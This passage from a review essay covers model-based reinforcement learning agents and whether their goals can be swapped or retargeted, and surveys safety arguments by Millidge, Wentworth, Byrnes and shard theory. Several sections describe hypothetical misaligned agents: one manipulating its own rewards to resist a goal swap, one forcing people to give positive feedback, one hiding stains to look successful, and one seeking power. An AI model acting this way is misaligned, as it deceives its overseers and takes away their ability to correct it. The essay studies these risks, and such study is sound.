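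A goal image also specifies things the owner doesn't care about. Suppose the image shows a sock in the laundry basket and the robot's arm at rest. One plan puts the sock in the basket but leaves the arm somewhere else, so 20 of the 196 patches differ from the image. Another plan leaves the sock on the floor and returns the arm to rest, so only 4 patches differ. If the planner weights every mismatch equally, it will choose the second plan.

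Changes in lighting cause a similar problem. Soltani and Agostinelli (2026), in *Stable Planning through Aligned Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the goal image shows a bright room and the room is now dark, there may be no sequence of actions that reaches the goal. They keep the world model fixed and train an extra network to map altered images to the latent states of their clean versions. With this network, their planner solved over 89% of Rubik's Cube problems and over 96% of Sokoban problems under many kinds of visual change.

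However, someone has to decide which changes the network should ignore, and goals that depend on those changes become impossible to express. Learning to ignore lighting makes the model more robust for most goals, but the owner can no longer use a picture to ask the robot to turn on a lamp.

### Missing the goal in latent space

The planner may fail to reach the goal even when the goal image is well chosen, because the goal's latent state comes from the encoder, while the plans' latent states come from a predictor that makes errors. Some methods try to reduce these errors while the agent acts. After each short stretch of movement, AdaJEPA adjusts the predictor slightly to fit what just happened. *GOALPOST* (Zou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) investigated why this helps.

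In Zou and colleagues' main test, which involved pushing blocks of four shapes, adaptation raised the success rate from 34.1% to 59.6%. To check whether this was because the model had learned more about how the blocks respond to different pushes, they split the change in its predictions into two parts. The shared shift, δ, is the average change across the plans being considered, and the remainder is what differs from plan to plan.

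Adding the same shift to every prediction has the same effect as moving the goal:

d(ẑ + δ, z_g) = d(ẑ, z_g − δ),

where d is the distance that the planner tries to reduce. Suppose, for example, that a latent state is a single number and the goal is 10. The original model predicts 9 for plan A and 12 for plan B, so the planner chooses A. If adaptation lowers both predictions by 3, they become 6 and 9, and the planner chooses B. It would have made the same choice if the predictions had stayed the same and the goal had moved to 13.

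With only the shared shift, the planner succeeded 58.0% of the time, achieving 94% of the gain from adaptation. With only the remainder, it succeeded 33.5% of the time, no better than without adaptation. Random shifts of the same size didn't help, and reversing the shared shift made the planner worse. Adaptation had mostly corrected the planner's aim and had taught the model little about the differences between actions.

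The result was less uniform elsewhere. Adding the shift helped in all 32 settings where adaptation gave a gain of at least 5 percentage points, but removing it clearly eliminated most of the gain in only 18. When the update also accounted for the planning cost, the rest of the update without the shift sometimes produced nearly the whole gain alone. The findings also apply only to planners that measure distance to a goal in latent space, not to those with a learned reward predictor.

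So for a reward swap, better performance after adaptation isn't good evidence of a better dynamics model. When Zou and colleagues quadrupled the learning rate, the model's predictions on held-out data became clearly worse, yet the gain in success rose to 29.9 points. The gain also depends on how success is measured. Success required both the block and the pusher to match the goal image, and counting only the block cut the gain by more than half.

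A shared shift can't correct errors that differ between plans, and a planner can still exploit those errors. Tian and colleagues found this with DINO-WM on the door task, where success fell when the search ran too long. Longer searches aren't always harmful, though. In the block-pushing test, the unadapted model improved from 23.2% to 41.0% between 3 and 30 rounds of search, then stopped improving.

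Frequent replanning limits the effect of prediction errors, because each new image replaces a prediction with an observation. On the door task, DINO-WM succeeded 74% of the time when it carried out a whole plan without new images, and 96% when it replanned.

### Goals in words

Another way to avoid the limits of goal images is to describe the goal in words and have a separate model judge the predicted results. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) combines a video-generating world model with Gemini 3.0 Flash, which handles images and text. Gemini proposes a movement, and the world model generates a video of what would happen. Gemini checks the video for problems, such as a collision with the rim of a basket, and corrects the movement. The planner then tries several nearby movements in the world model, and Gemini picks the one with the best predicted result.

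The researchers compared this with π₀.₅, a leading robot policy trained by imitation, and with a version of their own system that acted on Gemini's proposals without imagining the results:

| Test | π₀.₅ | Without imagination | World Action Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two familiar tasks in a row | 9.6% | 42.0% | 72.0% |
| Objects in new positions | 1.7% | 37.7% | 82.0% |
| New tasks in simulation | 10.0% | 40.0% | 78.0% |
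| New tasks on a real robot | 0% | 10.0% | 65.0% |

The middle column shows that much of the advantage over π₀.₅ in simulation came from Gemini, but predicting the results added at least 30 points in every test. Although the system could plan successes that weren't in its data, the new tasks weren't entirely new to the world model. Before the real-robot test, the model trained on ten failed attempts to put a green can in a basket, and the test was to put a green or purple can in the same basket.

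This method also makes the reward depend partly on Gemini's judgment. A bad plan can score well because the world model wrongly generates a video of success or because Gemini mistakes an accurate video of failure for success. Considering more candidate movements doesn't fix either error.

### When planning transfers better than imitation

Zhang and colleagues also prove two theorems about agents that face many tasks with the same dynamics but different rewards. An imitating agent sees what an expert does in each task, while a planning agent sees no expert but can explore and learn the dynamics.

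In the first theorem, there are S states, A actions and C tasks, each episode lasts H steps, and the planner knows the reward for every task. After K episodes, its shortfall from the best possible return is at most on the order of

√(H⁵S²A/K)

on every task, leaving out logarithmic factors. This follows directly from the reward-free exploration method of Jin and colleagues. For any imitating agent, there is a set of tasks on which the average shortfall is at least on the order of HSC/K, up to a maximum of H. The number of tasks appears only in the second expression because each exploratory step teaches the planner something that is useful for every task, while each demonstration covers only one.

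The imitator's bound falls faster as K grows, so the planner doesn't always win. For a shortfall of ε, the planner has the better bound only when the number of tasks, C, is at least about H⁴SA/ε. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 1, that is 4 million tasks. Using the tighter H³S²A/ε² bound for reward-free exploration instead would reduce the number to about 40,000. Zhang and colleagues argue that their robots meet this condition because people can describe an open-ended list of jobs for one workspace. But they tested only 15 tasks, so the theorem probably doesn't explain much of the difference in their results.

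The proof also shows that the planner's advantage comes from knowing the reward for every task. In the proof's hardest case, actions never change the state, and the right action in one task gives no information about the right action in another. Knowing the dynamics perfectly would not help an imitator in this case, and a planner that had to learn each reward separately would face the same lower bound. This is a strong argument for being able to insert a new reward, but it doesn't show that planning is better when both agents have the same information.

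The second theorem gives neither agent the rewards. It assumes that known features describe the states, actions and tasks, and that the expected reward has the form

φ(s, a)ᵀ Θ ψ(c),

where φ describes the state and action, ψ describes the task c, and Θ is a matrix that the planner has to learn. If exploration can cover every direction in the feature space, the planner's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, even on new tasks. In some of these environments, the best action switches so often as the task changes that an imitating policy from a restricted class can't represent it, however many demonstrations it sees. The restriction is that the policy scores actions with a polynomial in the task features whose degree is lower than the number of actions. A more flexible network might not have this problem.

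### When the recordings aren't enough

A model can't learn much about events that are missing from its recordings. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on some puzzle games and tested how well it predicted the rules of others. With its weights frozen, the model learned to predict few of the new rules. When it updated its weights after every step, it predicted half of them reliably within 36 occurrences. The researchers left out the rule for reaching the goal because it applied only once per level. A robot's recordings may have the same problem, since the event its owner cares about can be one of the rarest in the data.

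The usual remedy is to continue training once the reward is known. In *Generalist World Model Pre-Training for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Scannell and colleagues (2025) used a larger version of PlaNet's recurrent model without its reward predictor. They trained one model for each of two benchmarks, on recordings that mixed different bodies, tasks and levels of skill. They then let an agent practise each of 72 tasks for 150,000 steps with that task's reward. The agent's overall score was 35% higher than that of DreamerV3 trained from scratch for the same number of steps.

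The pretrained model often wasn't enough by itself, especially when the reward was hard to find. In those tasks, the agent's own experience covered few situations, so training in imagination had too few starting points. The new reward predictor learned from the same narrow experience and predicted the wrong rewards for other situations the world model could imagine. Further training on this experience also made the world model forget what it had learned from the recordings.

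Zhao and colleagues improved the results by finding old recordings that resembled the new task and reusing them during practice. They also guided the agent towards situations like those in the recordings, which gave the reward predictor more varied examples. Even a world model trained without rewards therefore needed data close to the new task, both to predict what would happen and to learn what earned reward.

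## Safety arguments that depend on a replaceable goal

Some AI safety arguments treat a system's knowledge and planning ability as things that could serve any goal. On the opposing view, training turns an agent into a set of habits that already contain its values, so there is no separate goal to replace. The two views predict different results when the reward is swapped, so PlaNet, Dreamer and MuZero can serve as test cases.

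The first view is related to the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Beren Millidge distinguishes two versions in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023). In the design version, people could build a capable system for any goal. In the runtime version, a single finished system could switch between arbitrary goals. Reward swaps test only the runtime version, since an agent that can't change its goal might still have been trained for a different one from the start.

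### Direct and amortised optimisation

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge (2022) bases a safety argument on the difference between direct optimisers, which are agents that search, and amortised optimisers, which are agents that run a trained policy.

With enough computation, a direct optimiser can behave in ways unrelated to its past behaviour. Millidge concludes that people can control a very powerful direct optimiser only through its reward function. An amortised agent repeats and generalises what earned reward in training, so it should stay closer to its past behaviour, and people can also shape it through the training data.

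A reward swap should take effect at the next decision in a direct optimiser, of which PlaNet is the best example. An amortised optimiser, such as Dreamer's actor, should behave as before until it is trained further.

The contrast is less sharp when the agent has to learn its world model. Millidge's example of a direct optimiser is a chess program that needs only the rules and a lot of computation. PlaNet searches in a learned model, so it can also fail in unfamiliar situations. An agent like this is less likely to be suddenly competent at a new goal, but its behaviour is no more predictable.

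Millidge expects advanced systems to be hybrids that rely mainly on amortisation, because planning everything from scratch takes so much computation. A model ready for every goal also has to keep information that the current goal doesn't need, and Millidge considers the resources needed for full generality prohibitive.

The theory of reward-free exploration supports this, but it also suggests a compromise, since preparing for a long list of known rewards takes far less data than preparing for every possible one. A system that can switch between many foreseeable goals may therefore be practical even if a fully general one isn't. One reader of Millidge's post suggested that foundation models, which learn from very broad data, already have this limited flexibility, since they can pursue most goals a person might plausibly have.

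### Retargeting a search

John Wentworth made the most direct proposal for using replaceability in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). It rests on two assumptions: that an AI system will develop an internal concept of something people would want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, and that training will produce a general-purpose search inside the system. People with good enough tools for reading neural networks could then do the following:

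1. Find the concept.
2. Find the search process.
3. Set the concept as the target of the search.

Wentworth argues that replacing the goal would eliminate the inner alignment problem, where a system may learn a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The designers would still have to choose a good target. They would probably also have to repeat the replacement during training, before a half-formed search could settle on a bad target.

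If this position is right, the agent will be almost as competent after a swap as before. PlaNet is again the closest example, but its engineers built the search, whereas Wentworth has in mind one that emerges within a trained network.

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Rohin Shah objected that search is too inefficient to account for most of a system's skill. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so most of its skill must come from choosing which plans to consider. Shah used the example of A*, a search algorithm guided by a heuristic that estimates the remaining distance to the goal. If someone changes the goal but keeps the old heuristic, it directs the search to the wrong places. Keeping MuZero's policy prior and value function after changing its reward causes much the same problem.

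Wentworth replied that a system can generate heuristics for new goals by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to any destination as its estimate. The tree search in the experiments with named properties often failed to reach distant goals, and such a heuristic might have helped. It would be less reliable in Sokoban, where a box can be one square from its target but stuck in a corner.

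Another commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, whose heuristics for winning would be of little use if the goal were to have as many pawns as possible. Its tables of solved endgames would also need recomputing. The commenter expected specialised heuristics to multiply a system's speed, so a retargetable system would struggle to compete. Someone replied that this disadvantage matters less if developers can retarget all the relevant systems, since those systems could then pursue human values inefficiently but well enough.

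Wentworth also pointed to people, who often take on unfamiliar goals at work. He gave the example of a colleague who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books abroad by Christmas. Shah eventually agreed that a trained system might contain a general search of this kind, and saw no strong reason why retargeting it would fail, but still expected real systems to be more specialised. The main question is how much of a system's competence is specific to its old goal, and in MuZero a lot of it is.

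### When the value function holds the goal

Steven Byrnes's *My AGI Threat Model* (2021) combines parts of both views. It describes a future system with a learned world model, a value function and a planner, and cites MuZero as a similar existing system. A separate reward function trains the value function, but the planner chooses plans that the value function rates highly.

According to Byrnes, the reward function and the value function can't be identical because they take different inputs. The reward function receives whatever its programmers give it, such as a signal from a button, while the value function receives the latent variables of the world model. Many value functions can also fit the same history of rewards. For example, an agent punished for lying might learn to dislike lying, or only getting caught.

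Byrnes's account predicts that a new reward will change the agent gradually, as training updates its values, and that the old goal will guide its plans in the meantime. MuZero is the best example of this. Byrnes also expects that an agent that understands its own training might protect its current values by manipulating the rewards it receives, which MuZero can't do. People do this when they put their phone across the room to avoid checking it. Such an agent could resist a swap and make it fail.

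In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), Byrnes considers editing the value function directly. Developers would find the system's concept of "human flourishing", give it a very high value and perhaps set all other values to zero. The system might then neglect to recharge its batteries. A perfect planner would work out that charging serves the new goal, but a real one probably needs stored values for useful steps such as charging.

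Byrnes therefore suggests letting the old values fade while the system learns new ones for steps that serve the new goal. The system would keep some of its competence, but both goals would influence its behaviour for a while. It might also come to value some of the useful steps for their own sake, and Byrnes admits these values could eventually compete with the intended goal.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) adds that long training can fit an agent's motivations too closely to a flawed reward. If the reward includes human feedback, for example, the agent might force people to give positive feedback. Thorough retraining after a swap removes more of the old goal but also gives the agent more chances to learn the new reward's mistakes.

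### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner developed shard theory as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes "shards" as influences on decisions, strengthened by reward and activated by particular contexts. If seeing a friend smile is rewarding, the thoughts that led to it become stronger, and the person becomes more likely to seek out friends in similar situations.

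Millidge reads shard theory as a description of amortised agents. On this reading, reward shapes an agent during training, but the agent doesn't consult it when choosing an action. Replacing the reward should therefore have no effect at first, and further training should strengthen some shards and weaken others. Among the three main agents, Dreamer's actor fits this description best, although Dreamer's world model is much less tied to one goal.

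ErisApprentice (2024) argues in *Shard Theory* that the emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning but leaves out top-down influences on learning. Such influences could make values depend less on the situations in which people acquired them. An agent that plans could also respond to a new goal when it has no suitable habit.

*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025), a preliminary study inspired by Wentworth's proposal, tested this more directly. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters and no separate world model, trained for a billion steps in Craftax. The researchers first looked for a representation of the agent's current goal, such as the next item it would collect. Their probes predicted these goals no better from the agent's internal activity than from its observations, and using the probes to alter that activity didn't redirect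 the agent.

They then trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with new rewards, such as one for killing cows or making torches. Copying only the most-changed weights back into the original agent was enough to match the retrained copies. Depending on the goal, this took about 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total. Copying the weights for two goals usually made the agent pursue both.

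The researchers interpret this as evidence of reflexes tied to particular goals, and they found no sign of a long-range planner that they could give any goal. That fits shard theory better than a retargetable search. But the small number of changed weights is less surprising because the retraining penalised changing them. Most of the new rewards were also for things that had been useful under the original reward, so the agent may already have had the necessary skills.

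### A goal that anyone can replace

If an agent's goal is easy to replace, people can correct it after training. For example, if a robot's reward encourages it to block the hallway, its owner could write a better reward and keep what the robot has learned about the house. If the goal is instead spread across the robot's habits, the owner has to retrain the robot and then check for remnants of the old behaviour.

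But the robot's knowledge would be just as useful to someone who gave it a harmful goal. Changing the sign of the cost made one planner flee a chaser, and the same edit could turn a planner that avoids people into one that pursues them. A bundled agent offers some protection because changing its goal takes training, but the Craftax experiment, where the additional training was only 5% as long as the original, suggests that little training may be needed.

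A good safety record under the old goal is also weak evidence of how the planner will behave under a new one. The new goal can lead it into situations it has not faced before, and its search may find plans that nobody has seen it use. Owners would therefore have to retest the planner after every swap and control who can change the goal.

Setting the wrong target is a further risk. Wentworth doubts that retargeting is robust enough for a superintelligent system, because a target that is only slightly wrong could be disastrous. The owner of a household robot can notice a wrong target and try again, but a much more capable system might not allow a second attempt. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) describe a related danger, in which systems learn misaligned goals that generalise beyond their training and pursue them by seeking power. Being able to replace such a goal would help only if people detected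 it while they could still change it.

### The pointers problem

Someone who wants to replace a goal also has to express the new one in a form the agent can use. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) divides retargeting into three steps: finding the part of the agent that holds its goal, choosing a new goal, and finding how the agent encodes that goal. PlaNet's separate reward predictor takes care of the first step but not the other two.

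Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that the difficulty starts with human values. People care about latent variables in their own models of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. They also want these things to be real, so they want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy. The pointers problem is to find what these variables correspond to in the world or in another agent's model.

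Suppose u(x) is how much a person values a situation described by the variables x, and z is the latent state of a planner's model. The planner then needs a translation f so that it can maximise the expected value of

u(f(z)).

Nobody may know f, and sometimes it may not exist. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts.

Fitting a reward predictor to human labels doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose the owner labels photographs of shirts as clean or dirty. Washing a shirt gets it clean 90% of the time, while folding it with the stain underneath makes it look clean every time. A predictor trained on these labels will score washing at 0.9 and folding at 1, so the planner will fold. Wentworth's own example is an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and learns to prefer genocides that stay out of the news.

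Observing what people do leaves the same gap, because their choices depend on what they believe and reveal little about how much they value things they can't affect. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) also points out that many different values are consistent with any given behaviour.

Demski (2021), in a reply also titled *The Pointers Problem*, noted that people were using the name for several related problems. This may be why the proposed solutions address different parts of the problem.

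Wentworth hopes that some concepts are natural abstractions, meaning that very different minds would arrive at them because they are useful for prediction. *The Plan* (2025) uses the example of a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules soon wipe out almost all the information about their starting positions and speeds, so any observer has to predict the gas's behaviour from its energy, volume and number of molecules. If "clean shirt" is similarly natural, a world model may already contain a good match for it. But Wentworth still lists as an open problem the question of how networks represent such structure. One reader objected that concepts like love and humour may depend on how human minds work, and so may not be natural for an AI.

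This hope also depends on how the world model was trained. Dreamer's world model is a more promising place to look for human concepts than MuZero's, because training a model to predict its surroundings is more likely to produce natural abstractions.

Byrnes suggests looking for a concept by recording which parts of a system become active when someone in a video says "human flourishing". Those parts might instead represent a person saying the words, so developers would need to check when else the parts are active and what they connect to. A concept like "I am being helpful" is even harder to find this way, because developers can't tell from the system's behaviour whether the system is sincere. Wentworth, by contrast, guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express in a system's own concepts than "human values".

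Rewards that refer to named properties avoid part of the problem, and so do language models that judge the predicted results. In the shirt example, though, neither would help if the stain were hidden in every predicted image.

Byrnes argues in *Reward function design* that if developers could write the right motivation perfectly in code, they could put it straight into the planner and wouldn't need reinforcement learning to instil it. A clean reward swap assumes that they have already worked out how to write the new goal this way.

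### From small agents to general systems

Experiments with small agents can disprove general claims about where goals are stored. MuZero shows that an agent can have a planner without having a replaceable goal, and Dreamer shows that a world model trained alongside a reward need not be specific to that reward.

It's much harder to tell which pattern will be more common in general systems. Most of the agents here learned from one or a few rewards. Training on many goals may produce more reusable knowledge, as it did in the experiments that recovered world models from agents with several goals. The Craftax paper similarly suggests that agents based on language models may have learned about almost any goal people would want to give them.

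You also can't tell from the training method whether a network contains a search. The Craftax study cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues and by Bush and colleagues on an agent that was trained without an explicit world model but still plans internally, searching forwards and backwards. Millidge thought in 2022 that powerful internal search would be difficult because a network's forward pass has a fixed number of steps, but noted that larger networks or new designs could change this. A language model that reasons in writing can also spread a search over many passes.

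The pointers problem mostly doesn't arise in the small experiments, because a simulator can usually supply their rewards exactly. Success in these experiments shows that an agent can use a well-specified goal, but it is little evidence that anyone could specify human flourishing.

They also provide little evidence about what happens when an agent's concepts change after the swap. Byrnes gives the example of a system that wants to do what its user wants. It may start by treating the user as a single rational agent, then learn that people have contradictory wishes, and it is unclear what its goal would then mean. Researchers could test a simple version of this with PlaNet by inserting a new reward predictor, training the world model further on new data, and checking whether the unchanged predictor still recognises the goal. Testing whether an agent would resist a swap would require a different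 kind of agent, because PlaNet, Dreamer and MuZero have no model of their own training.
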